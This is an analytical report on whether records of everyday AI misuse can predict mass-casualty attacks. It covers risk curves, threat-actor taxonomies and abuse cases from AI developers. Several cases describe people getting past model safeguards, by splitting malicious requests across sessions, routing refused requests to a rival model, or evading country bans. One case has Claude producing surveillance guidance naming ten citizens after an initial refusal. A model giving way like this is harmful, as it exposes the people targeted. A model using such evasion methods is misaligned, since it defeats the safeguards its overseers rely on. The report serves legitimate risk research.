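# Are the people behind everyday AI misuse the same people who attempt mass killing?

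## Everyday AI misuse, mass-casualty attempts and the question between them

Everyday misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is common and mostly low in severity. It includes scams, opportunistic hacking and forbidden questions asked of a chatbot out of curiosity. A mass-casualty attempt is a deliberate effort to kill many people at once, whether or not it succeeds. The companies that build AI models and the governments that regulate them hold thousands of records of everyday misuse, but none of a catastrophe that someone caused with AI. They want to use these records to estimate how likely such a catastrophe is. How much the records can help depends largely on whether the people who run scams and break into company networks are also the people who might try to kill thousands.

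The record of everyday AI misuse is already large. The FBI's first count of AI-related fraud included 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses for 2025, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That is about $40,000 per complaint. The true number is probably higher, because the FBI counted only schemes where the complaint mentioned AI, as the marketing news site PPC Land reported. A victim who never suspected a cloned voice would not mention one.

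AI developers can observe misuse of their own models directly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company, which makes the Claude models, shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of them, a network of dating apps used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so the collection leans towards serious misuse. It contains no mass killing, but it does include Russian spies, a rocket-building cell in Yemen and five biology cases involving working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

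One reason to put everyday misuse on the same scale as a catastrophe is that safety engineers define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) surveys how other industries turn that definition into hard limits. US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than one chance in a billion per flight-hour. Such limits more often cover several levels of severity than a single one, which makes them limits on a curve of likelihood against severity. An AI company could similarly cap, for example, how much a new model may add to the chance that a terrorist acquires a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues regard current estimates of AI risk as too unreliable to decide such matters alone, and they advise companies to rely mainly on limits to what a model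 can do. But a company needs some idea of the risk to decide how capable is too capable, so it would still want a curve.

### Severity, bulk and tail

Severity is the size of the harm that one incident does. Analysts usually measure it in deaths or, for cyber losses, in money. A scam that empties a pension account kills nobody, so nearly all recorded everyday misuse has zero severity when measured in deaths. Measuring in money counts the scams, but analysts must then put a price on a life to compare them with a pandemic.

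Take an invented country that logs 10,000 incidents of AI misuse in ten years, and count severity in deaths.

| Deaths in one incident | Incidents in ten years | Incidents a year at this severity or worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 1,000 |
| 1 to 9 | 90 | 10 |
| 10 to 99 | 9 | 1 |
| 100 to 999 | 1 | 0.1 |

Plotting the right-hand column with deaths on the horizontal axis and yearly frequency on the vertical axis gives a frequency-severity curve. It shows how many incidents a year the country should expect at or above each death toll. The bulk is the part of the curve with the most incidents, here the 9,900 without a death and most of those with few deaths. The tail is the rare, severe part, here the single attack that killed more than a hundred people and anything worse that the country has not yet seen. There is no agreed boundary between the two, and for most purposes its exact location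 does not matter.

Mass-casualty attempts deserve attention out of proportion to their number because they can cause most of the harm. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, point out that the great majority of American terrorism deaths happened on 11 September 2001, and that wars between great powers account for most war deaths. A regulator who estimated the risk of everyday misuse exactly, but was wrong about the risk of mass-casualty attempts by a factor of a hundred, could therefore misjudge most of the harm to the public.

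### Carrying the curve past the data

The invented country has recorded only one attack with more than a hundred deaths, and its government wants to know how often to expect one with a hundred thousand. In the table, each tenfold rise in deaths cuts the frequency by a factor of ten. The simplest assumption is that this pattern continues, which gives 0.01 attacks a year with at least 1,000 deaths and 0.0001 a year with at least 100,000, or one in ten thousand years. A curve that falls by the same factor for every tenfold rise in severity is called a power law, or Pareto distribution.

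Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolated this way from real data, in a calculation they called naive. Earlier studies of terrorism with chemical and biological weapons had found that each tenfold rise in deaths makes an attack about three times less likely. Extrapolated, that ratio gives an attack about a 1 in 70,000 chance of killing more than five billion people. They then assumed one attack a year and a one-in-ten chance that an attack on that scale would end in human extinction, which gives an annual extinction risk from bioterrorism of about 1.4 in a million. The largest attack they cite as an example, by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, had somewhat more than 1,000 casualties, so the calculation extrapolates to an attack several million times larger.

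They offered the figure as a rough guess and noted that no historical record exists at the top of the scale. The problem is that the rate of one attack a year rests on lists of biocrimes and bioterrorism in which many entries are hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. A rash of new hoaxes would raise the yearly rate, and with it the estimated chance of extinction, even if nobody able to end the species had appeared. Estimating the chance of mass killing from the rate of dating scams would require extrapolating even further, because everything on their lists at least concerned biological weapons.

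The extension rests on an assumption about causes. Under the power-law view, as *Dragon-kings* (2012) describes it, small, large and extreme events belong to one population and come from the same mechanism. This is reasonable for earthquakes. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) argues that, under the approximate law relating the size of earthquakes to their number, a large earthquake is just one that started small and kept going. Counting tremors therefore means counting events that could have grown into large earthquakes.

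When a fraud such as a romance scam goes unusually well, it takes more money from more victims. It never turns into an epidemic, because that requires someone who wants to cause one.

Some distributions do break near the top. The physicist Didier Sornette calls the events beyond the break dragon-kings. The name refers to countries where private fortunes follow a power law except for the royal family's, which is many times larger than the law predicts. His *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) presents evidence for such outliers in six different systems and stresses that no single method will diagnose them all. They are even harder to diagnose in AI misuse, because the recorded cases are all far less severe than the ones in dispute. Suppose the invented country also has one small group with a 1 in 500 chance each year of releasing a pathogen that kills 100,000 people,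 which is twenty times the frequency on the extended line. In 49 decades out of 50, the group would add nothing to the table, and the line would look just as straight.

### The separation argument

The case against reading the tail from everyday misuse uses two terms. An actor type is a class of people or organisations alike in motive, resources and skill. A population is all the actors, of one or more types, whose acts produce a given set of incidents. The argument then has four premises:

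1. Everyday misusers and those who attempt mass killing differ in motive, resources and skill.
2. Few people or groups move from one population to the other.
3. The most severe outcomes come almost wholly from those who attempt mass killing.
4. Data on everyday misusers do not constrain the quantities that fix the contribution of those who attempt mass killing: how many there are, how often they try, how often they succeed and how many people they kill.

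Data on everyday misuse cannot by themselves establish how likely mass-casualty attacks are, though they could be one input to an estimate. This argument does not address whether a catastrophe is likely. If it is right, the amount of AI fraud in a given year, whether low or high, is not a reason to expect fewer or more mass killings.

The difference between the populations does not by itself support the conclusion. Amateur chess players differ from grandmasters in skill and often in motive, yet the number of amateurs in a country is decent evidence about its grandmasters, because grandmasters start as amateurs. If scammers and hackers regularly went on to attempt mass killing, counts of scammers would be informative in the same way. The conclusion therefore also depends on the second premise, that they do not regularly do so, which has to be supported by evidence about their careers.

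Skill is also the least stable of the three differences. It matters because, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), an actor's technical sophistication helps to estimate both whether a misuse is feasible and how far it can go. But Anthropic reports, under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", that AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state-backed teams and individuals in cyber operations. A hacktivist with stolen access keys and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against many victims that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If the same happened in biology, the populations would differ mainly in motive, which might still be enough to support the argument.

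The claim that the worst outcomes come almost entirely from people who intend them is more likely to hold for deaths than for financial losses. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) expect the greatest impact where a technology appeals to an actor who is both extremely capable and set on causing a lot of harm. They expect attacks to become more frequent and the median attack to grow when a tool lets in less skilled attackers. The median attack can grow for years while the worst attack stays the same size.

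But criminals can also do more damage than they mean to. Anthropic's cases include extortionists who broke into an energy company and claimed they could control the current of car chargers in customers' homes. An intrusion like that could in principle cause large losses that nobody wanted, so everyday misuse also carries some risk of rare, extreme harm.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which gets some support from researchers' own practice. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), bases its estimate on case studies of bioterrorism, comparisons with rare events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with biologists and biosecurity experts, but not on counts of scams. *Dark Speculation* (2025) starts from the bleaker position that many of the risks are "not only unobserved but unanticipated".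 It proposes that one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes while insurance underwriters independently estimate their probabilities and costs. Both methods rely heavily on judgement. The separation argument explains why people resort to that judgement, but does not make it more accurate.

### The case for using everyday data

Opponents of the separation argument can point out that small incidents are the only plentiful evidence. The usual substitute is structured estimates by experts, and according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the proper use and limits of this method for advanced AI remain underexplored. A regulator would need a strong reason to discard thousands of observations in favour of a few interviews. Insurers, who have to set prices, already look to the incident record for signs of rare, extreme losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*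 (2026) finds that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses per incident appear to be rising, and concludes that a few very severe events could come to dominate the expected loss. Its examples, which range from a wrongly described airline refund to wrongful-death lawsuits, show a real trend in severity but not in attempted mass murder.

The stronger half of the case is that both groups use the same models and meet the same safeguards, so a weakness that a fraudster finds is open to everyone else. Anthropic's cases support this fairly well. An Iranian operator building phishing tools found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards held up less consistently when he broke the work into small pieces and spread them over later sessions. The rocket-builders in Yemen, who had quite different aims, also split their work across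 sessions and got some of their requests through. Anthropic adds that a way of running largely autonomous attacks, which it first documented in a suspected state-sponsored campaign in November 2025, has since spread to every class of actor it investigated. On this view, everyday misuse is useful evidence of what the models will do for people with bad intentions, even though most of the people involved were thieves.

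Much of that is compatible with the separation argument. A model's capability and the rate at which its safeguards fail are shared factors, meaning that they affect several types of actor and an analyst can learn about them from any of those types. The disagreement is over how much of the risk of mass-casualty attacks these shared factors determine. Suppose hackers in the invented country's log complete twice as many break-ins after a new model comes out. An analyst might then raise the hidden group's yearly chance of success from 1 in 500 to 1 in 250, provided that help with hacking carries over to microbiology, which is doubtful. But even ten thousand hacking cases would not have given the analyst the original 1 in 500.

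## How actor types differ in motive, resources and skill

Testing the first premise of the separation argument requires identifying the everyday misusers and the would-be mass killers. Eight actor types cover most of them.

Curious users ask a chatbot forbidden questions to see whether it will answer. Fraudsters trick people out of money, for example with a cloned voice or an invented romance. Opportunistic hackers break into any poorly protected computers they find. Organised criminals, including ransomware crews who encrypt a victim's files and charge for the key, run crimes like these as a business with staff and suppliers. Violent individuals plan to kill on their own, out of grievance, hatred or a wish for fame. Political terrorist groups kill for goals such as territory or a change of policy. Apocalyptic groups want mass death itself, or believe that it will bring about the world they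 hope for. State programmes are the agencies, laboratories and military units that governments run for espionage, sabotage and war.

The table shows what is typical of each type, and its entries are rough judgements. Individual cases vary a great deal within a row.

| Actor type | Motive | Resources | Skill | Tolerance of getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious users | Interest, boredom | A chatbot subscription | Usually none in the field they ask about | Low, though few have committed a crime |
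| Fraudsters | Money | From one phone to a staffed call centre | Persuasion and moving money | Low |
| Opportunistic hackers | Money, notoriety, a grudge | Up to about $10,000 | From borrowed tools to professional ability | Low |
| Organised criminals | Money over many years | Up to millions of dollars | Experienced specialists | Moderate: police interest is a business cost |
| Violent individuals | Grievance, hatred, fame | Personal savings | Usually little beyond ordinary weapons | High: many expect prison or death |
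| Terrorist groups with political aims | Territory, policy, recognition | From a few thousand dollars to millions | Mostly guns and explosives | High for attackers, lower for leaders |
| Apocalyptic groups | Mass death, or what should follow it | Members' donations, occasionally tens of millions | Depends on whom they recruit | High once the attack has begun |
| State programmes | Security, advantage over rivals | Up to about $1 billion for one operation | The highest | Depends on the likely retaliation |

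The first four types account for nearly all everyday misuse, and attempts at mass killing come mainly from the other four. States appear in both groups because their spies and propagandists also use chatbots.

Some classifications add insiders, people who attack an organisation from within. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists their motives as grievance, money and error. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with hidden loyalties planted in AI models, lists ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance. Inside access increases what people can do, but their motives could fit almost any of the eight types, so insiders have no row of their own. Automated attackers have no row either, because *Data Governance* gives their motive as "Whatever the operator's is". *AI Integrity* counts a misaligned AI, one pursuing goals that emerged by accident in training, as a threat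 actor, but that is a different danger from misuse by people.

### Motive and the ceiling on deaths

Killing works against a fraudster's interests, because a dead victim sends no more money and a death brings detectives and publicity that a drained savings account rarely attracts. A fraudster who acquired the means to poison a city would gain nothing by using it and would set off a nationwide manhunt. The profit motive therefore leads fraudsters to do much less harm than they might be able to. Organised criminals have the same reason for restraint and more to lose, since they have a business to protect.

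An apocalyptic group has no such reason to stop, because it counts each further death as progress. It stops when its microbial cultures die, its chemists fail or the police arrive. Only its ability limits the death toll, so an increase in ability can lead directly to more deaths.

Terrorist groups with political aims fall between these extremes. They want deaths, but they also want supporters, and a massacre can lose them both sympathy and a place in negotiations. Brian Jenkins, an American terrorism scholar, argued in the 1970s that terrorists wanted a large audience more than a large death toll. But the attacks of September 2001 showed that political aims don't set a fixed limit on how many people a group will try to kill.

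Violent individuals often have no limit on how many people they would kill, but most lack the ability to kill more than a few dozen, and many are in a hurry. James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates. Of these, 98 per cent concluded within three years, and in about one in five the planning took ten days or less, which is enough time to buy a gun but not to learn to grow a pathogen.

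Many hackers could do far more damage than they do. In *The Digital Underworld* (2016), published by the American research organisation RAND, RAND management scientist Martin Libicki remarked that "the bad guys can bring down a network, but very few want to". Most intruders want money. *Cybercrime* (2025), by Google Threat Intelligence Group, reports that Google's incident-response firm, Mandiant, handled almost four times as many break-ins by financially motivated attackers as by state-backed ones in 2024. Those figures cover only cases that clients brought to one firm, so they miss state spies who went undetected. Still, they fit Libicki's remark that restraint, more than inability, explains why so few networks are brought down permanently.

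### Money and skill come by degree

The differences in resources and skill are much less sharp. A 2024 RAND report on protecting AI models from theft sorted cyber operations into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which covers protecting the research ideas behind the models, uses the same definitions.

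| Tier | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Who operates at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Many professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
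| OC4 | 100 from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, some years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

An attacker can move up much of this scale by earning money and hiring people. A lone professional who earns enough to hire nine experienced colleagues has gone most of the way from OC2 to OC3. The British defence institute RUSI's *Why Biasing Advanced Persistent Threats over Cybercrime is a Security Risk* reports that criminals have already acquired money and techniques once thought exclusive to government intelligence.

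AI is making it easier for actors to become more capable. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, a 2026 review of abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, found that attackers mostly use language models to speed up work they already do, and rarely for new kinds of attack. It describes JadePuffer, in July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely. JadePuffer's operators presumably wanted money, as ransomware operators usually do.

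Money does not distinguish the two groups either. Zhang estimates that the September 11 attacks, which killed almost 3,000 people, cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars. He puts the campaigns of Conti, a ransomware gang, in a higher spending tier. Conti reportedly spent about $6 million in a year on salaries, tools and services.

RAND's tier OC3 includes both criminal groups that lose money when people die and terrorist organisations that may want people dead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that the tier groups these actors together because defending against any of them takes a comparable investment. This grouping is useful for planning security, but knowing that an actor is OC3 helps very little in estimating the chance of a massacre.

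RAND considers willingness in one place. Experts scored how likely each tier of attacker was to succeed with each of 38 attack methods, taking into account whether the attacker would go ahead given the costs and risks. But the scores cover only whether someone would take those risks to steal a model, so they can't be used to judge whether that person would kill.

### Motive as a gate

Two other classifications do record motive. Security teams use Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), a common format, to share reports about attackers. The standards body OASIS (2021) approved version 2.1, which grew out of specifications that the US Department of Homeland Security had contributed. It has twelve types of threat actor, including criminals, hackers and terrorists, and seven levels of sophistication. A code listing of its terms, *STIX 2.1 open vocabularies and enums*, also gives six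 levels of resources, from "individual" to "government", and ten motivations:

- accidental
- coercion
- dominance
- ideology
- notoriety
- organisational gain
- personal gain
- personal satisfaction
- revenge
- unpredictable

Motive matters to defenders because it affects how an attacker behaves. According to the specification, as reproduced on the software documentation site pkg.go.dev, a spy with a nationalist ideology may work quietly for years, whereas a vandal seeking notoriety may mount an intense attack and then lose interest. This section of the standard builds on a 2015 publication from the chipmaker Intel. But the standard's list of motives would put both the spy and a member of an apocalyptic cult under "ideology". The list covers why someone attacks but not how many deaths they would accept, which matters most for the risk of mass killing.

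Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method that companies use to estimate financial losses from cyber incidents, divides attackers into threat communities, such as cybercriminals, nation states and insiders, whose members have similar aims and abilities. For each community, the analyst estimates how often its members come into contact with a target, how likely they are to act when they do, and how likely the attack is to get past the defences. The probability of action depends on what the attackers expect to gain and on the effort and risk involved. The analyst accounts for skill separately, by comparing the community's capability with the strength of the defences.

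Adapted to mass killing, the calculation has three factors:

Successful attacks a year = number of actors × chance that an actor tries in a year × chance that a try succeeds

Motive mostly determines the middle factor, and if that factor is zero, the product is zero however large the other two are. Skill and money mostly affect the last factor, where a little more of either slightly raises the chance of success.

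Suppose the invented country's hidden group has a 1 in 5 chance each year of attempting a mass killing, and an attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding. The yearly risk from the group is then 1 in 500. The country also has 20,000 fraudsters. If none of them would ever attempt a mass killing, doubling their number or their skill adds nothing to the risk.

The separation between fraudsters and mass killers is probably not complete. Suppose each fraudster has a one-in-a-million chance each year of attempting mass killing, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success because fraudsters lack training. All 20,000 fraudsters together would then add a risk of 1 in 500,000 a year, compared with 1 in 500 for the hidden group. If each fraudster's chance of making an attempt were one in a thousand, their combined risk would equal the hidden group's. The argument therefore holds if few fraudsters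 turn to mass killing, but it depends on how often they actually do.

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, treat the likelihood of malicious use as depending on actors' skills, resources and intentions as well as on the AI system, and they describe these three traits of actors as hard to ascertain. They note that observed misuse can shed light on intent, but that the sample is skewed because some misuse is designed to stay secret. Usage logs also omit any apocalyptic group that has never opened an account.

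### Why few actors score high on all three

Someone likely to succeed in killing thousands needs the wish, the skill and enough money, and each is uncommon by itself. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in a country of 50 million adults, one in a million wants mass death and one in 10,000 could produce a dangerous pathogen. Fifty people would then have the wish. If wish and skill are unrelated, the expected number who have both is 0.005, or one person for every 200 countries of that size. If AI raised the share with the skill to one in a hundred, the expected number would rise to 0.5, or one person for every two such countries, even though no more people wanted mass death.

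This calculation's weak point is its assumption that the traits are unrelated. People usually gain skill and money through careers and institutions, which give them something to lose, so the combination could be rarer than multiplication implies. Attackers do seem to have little money. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Much of the skill is also hard to buy. According to the bioweapons scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whom Zhang cites, weapons programmes have struggled with tacit knowledge, the hands-on competence that written instructions do not convey.

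Groups can recruit people who have what other members lack, so a large group can combine a leader's wish to kill with a chemist's training. Zhang cites research linking the size and connectedness of terrorist organisations to how many people they kill, and he estimates that Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in today's money on its sarin programme. However, a large group also has to pay, house and trust more people, any of whom may talk to the police. The illustration therefore fits lone attackers better than organisations, and the rare exceptions among organisations matter more than the average.

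### Zhang's six attributes and the developers' policies

Zhang's classification dates from June 2026 and describes an actor by six attributes:

- **Technical sophistication** runs from typing prompts to altering a model's internal parameters.
- **Prior domain knowledge** is what the actor already knows about, say, microbiology.
- **Organisational capacity** runs from a single person or tiny cell to an institution of a hundred or more.
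- **Operational infrastructure** covers laboratories, computers and other assets that the actor can already use.
- **Financial capacity** runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million.
- **Time horizon** runs from under a day to more than six months.

All six of Zhang's factors are capacities. He set out to classify whatever would help an adversary do harm with AI, so he left out motive. This suits his purpose of helping developers design realistic safety tests. A test of whether a novice could follow a model's laboratory advice needs to specify the novice's training, budget and time, but not what the novice wants. Time horizon comes closest to motive, since spending six months on something takes commitment, but a thief can be that committed too.

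One of his worked examples shows why this is a problem for anyone estimating frequency. He describes a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, who works alone in a shared university laboratory with less than $1,000, several months and only basic experience of AI. The six ratings describe what this researcher could do but leave out the radicalisation that makes the researcher a concern, so they also fit a great many graduate students.

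The companies' own descriptions are looser still. Zhang collected every phrase describing a threat actor in the safety policies of twelve AI developers, as they stood on 21 April 2026, for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no actor for either threat. Magic, a small developer of coding models, gave one of the fullest descriptions, of a malicious actor with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Amazon described its weapons actor as "a non-subject matter expert". Microsoft referred to low-skilled actors and to "a well-resourced and expert actor", and OpenAI's phrases included "terrorists" and "professional hackers".

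Zhang objects that such phrases don't define who counts as an expert or how much money makes someone well resourced. Two companies can then believe they are measuring the same risk while assuming quite different attackers. He also finds that major developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have mostly published no description of attackers. He cites DeepSeek and MiniMax as examples. These developers cannot withdraw a model once people have copied it, so they have the most reason to think beforehand about who will use it.

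Most of the phrases he collected describe training, money or team size, and motive appears only in words such as "malicious" and "terrorists". This may be enough for setting limits on a model's abilities. But to work out how many attacks to expect under its limit, a company would also have to estimate how many low-skilled people want to build a weapon, and the policies give no basis for that number.

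### A ransomware crew that shuts a hospital

Suppose criminals encrypt a large hospital's records for ransom. Ambulances go elsewhere, surgeons postpone operations, and the risk of death among 1,000 seriously ill patients rises from 3 to 3.5 per cent. Five more people die, though the criminals did not mean to kill anyone. Criminals who want only money have caused deaths, so a financial motive does not rule them out.

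Criminals differ in how much they care about harming people. In 2020 the justice ministry of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia reported that extortionists had encrypted systems at Düsseldorf's university hospital, apparently while trying to attack the university. When the police told them that patients were in danger, they withdrew their demand and handed over the key. Other groups attack hospitals deliberately, because a hospital that cannot treat its patients is under pressure to pay quickly. These groups accept some deaths as a side effect, which puts them between fraudsters and terrorists in their willingness to harm people.

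Even so, reaching 5,000 deaths at that rate would take a thousand hospitals. Long before then, the crew would become a military target and have far more ransom demands than it could negotiate. The profit motive therefore limits deaths to a number above zero but low compared with a pandemic. This limit fails if the crew loses control, for instance by releasing malicious software that spreads by itself to hospitals the crew never chose. The severity then depends on how the software spreads rather than on what the crew wants. Records of everyday misuse are relevant to this danger because ordinary criminals would cause it with their ordinary tools.

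### A state that could but is deterred

A government with a biological weapons programme has the money, trained staff, secure laboratories and time that a violent individual lacks. If its rulers hold back because they expect devastating retaliation, they resemble the fraudster in that both would lose by mass killing. But the fraudster would have no use for mass death even if there were no police, whereas the rulers might change their minds if they were losing a war and expected to die anyway, or if they thought nobody could trace an outbreak to them.

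The chance that a state will attempt mass killing may be close to zero for decades and then rise within weeks. Some classifications allow for part of this. *AI Integrity* has a column for the consequences an actor would face if caught, and for a state that tampers with AI models it lists diplomatic repercussions and perhaps sanctions. A state that killed thousands would face much worse, so its tolerance of getting caught depends on the act as well as the actor.

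Counting a state's hacking operations does little to predict whether it will use a weapon of mass destruction. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, and its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. Even a complete count would mainly show that governments are willing to spy, which has few consequences for them when they are caught. The chance that a deterred government will one day use such a weapon depends on its wars, alliances and leaders, which an analyst would have to study directly.

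## Who has been caught misusing AI models

Fraudsters, spies and would-be killers all use the same few chatbots, so a developer's usage logs could cover every type of actor. Outsiders never see those logs, only reports in which the company's investigators describe some of the operations they have shut down. Police and terrorism researchers keep a separate record of violent plots in which a suspect was found to have asked a chatbot for help.

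Anthropic's September 2026 report is the richest of the company reports, with cases in seven harm areas. Six are familiar kinds of misuse. The other is distillation, or training one AI model on another's answers, which Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of doing covertly to copy Claude's abilities. The report contains 44 cases if each operation is counted separately.

| Harm area | Cases | Who was behind them |
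|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 10 | Nearly all state-aligned bodies or their contractors |
| Influence operations | 9 | Four tied to governments, the rest to firms for hire, parties or opposition groups |
| Distillation | 7 | Chinese AI developers |
| Hacking | 6 | Two espionage groups, three money-seeking groups, one political activist |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | Three actors in China, two in Russia, one in Yemen |
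| Biology | 5 | Working scientists |
| Scams and fraud | 1 | An app studio in China |

The table lists the cases that Anthropic's investigators thought were worth writing up. None involves a curious user, although curious users are probably the largest group that sets off safeguards. Only one is a scam, whereas the FBI logged more than 22,000 complaints about AI-related fraud for 2025.

### Fraudsters and criminal hackers

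In the dating-app scam from April 2026, the studio used Claude to build more than 20 apps and to write about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, roughly 90 for each person it reached. It also paid real people to appear alongside the AI personas, about one for every three, so that suspicious customers could have a live video call. Customers bought more messages with in-app coins. Some told their match about a serious illness or acute distress, and Claude replied in character.

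OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, has eight case studies, three of them about scams. In August the company banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, a Cambodian border town. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* lists the operation's scams as romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation.

The criminal hackers in Anthropic's collection also hacked for a living. Several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, used Claude to find passwords and access keys that companies had left exposed, then to copy the data they unlocked. In one intrusion, a single stolen key led to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.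 A Russian-speaking actor tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes similar people misusing Google's own model, Gemini, and other companies' tools. According to CyberInsider, its September edition included a financially motivated attacker who built and launched a large password-stealing operation in under six hours. State-backed hackers were building the same kind of system, in which AI agents scan for targets and work around their own failures. By November, the group described attackers as increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous systems of many agents.

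Google's reports draw on break-ins investigated by its incident-response firm, the hacking groups it tracks and whatever its own defences catch. They therefore mainly cover hackers, and someone planning a shooting alone would be unlikely to appear in them.

Hackers also steal access to AI. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* cites Google's finding that prices for stolen AI accounts on underground markets more than doubled in 2026. A thief with someone else's account gets free computing and is harder to identify, because the developer's logs show the account's rightful owner. The political activist in Anthropic's table used stolen access to run a month-long campaign against European parties, media and think tanks. Working alone, the activist broke into at least 14 organisations and built a website for looking up a movement's supporters by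 name.

### States and the people they pay

The Russian espionage operation resembles the known work of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic counted more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operators copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. A Chinese-speaking espionage group, probably based in Hunan province, targeted about 50 organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company.

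More cases involved surveillance than any other kind of misuse. A consultant who was probably working for Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards, all those on the country's three mobile networks. The system can write a dossier on any phone number without a court order. In China, someone using an account linked to the police asked Claude for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens and described how to control each of them.

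Most of the influence operations reached few people. Anthropic rated eight of the nine it described on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for material confined to a single online community, to six. The highest rating was four, for an operation that spread through a radio station in the Central African Republic.

OpenAI caught a more successful campaign, run by Russians. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published on 8 October 2026, covers this campaign and an Iranian one. The Russians ran a fake think tank in Latin America with local employees who seem not to have known whom they worked for. OpenAI found signs that politicians in several countries had publicly commented as a result, and it put the campaign in category five, the first it has rated at that level. The Iranian campaign placed nearly 100 articles in real news outlets under invented journalists'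 names. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* adds that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts either campaign used.

According to CNA, the Russian operators also asked ChatGPT to find events in the target countries that they could claim credit for, so a count of the campaign's successes based on its internal reports would be too high.

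Many of the people in these cases were not officials. OpenAI thought the Iranian campaign looked like the work of a hired commercial firm, and Anthropic suspected contractors behind two of its Chinese surveillance cases. Anthropic also found a French advertising agency running about 70 fake news sites whose political slant depended on the client. Such contractors want money, as fraudsters do, but their activities resemble those of state programmes. To classify them by actor type, an analyst has to consider the client's motive, which may not be clear from the logs.

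### Weapons work

Of the cases Anthropic has collected, the Yemen cell comes closest to a terrorist group or militia, though the company does not name an organisation behind it. The cell worked on three rocket and missile programmes, one with a stated range of more than 2,000 kilometres. It used Claude in place of the software engineers that such programmes normally employ. The cell test-fired one rocket, and within hours its members asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. Banning their accounts will not have ended the work, because they had already built simulation software that runs without Claude.

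The other five weapons cases look like ordinary military development and buying. A Chinese researcher with links to military institutes built software for planning attacks on air defences, and midway through changed its default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. A Russian freelance team worked on attack drones meant to choose their own targets. The other three cases involved drafting a proposal for a naval weapon, gathering published information about foreign weapons, and buying goods with both civilian and military uses for Russian customers.

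In the four cases of actual weapons design, the actors already had the expertise and the hardware. Claude saved them time and staff. We can therefore learn a good deal from these cases about how AI helps existing programmes, but very little about whether it is creating new ones. None of them is a mass-casualty attempt yet, although a missile of the kind the Yemen cell wanted could be used in one.

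### Five biology cases

All five scientists got around Anthropic's ban on customers in certain countries. The company does not claim that any of them meant harm, and it does not name the countries or institutions.

In May 2026 a safety filter blocked a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to be done at a military research institute. Investigators then found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, some with military associations, covert access to American models. Its developers had set it up to send a request to a competitor's model if Claude refused it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

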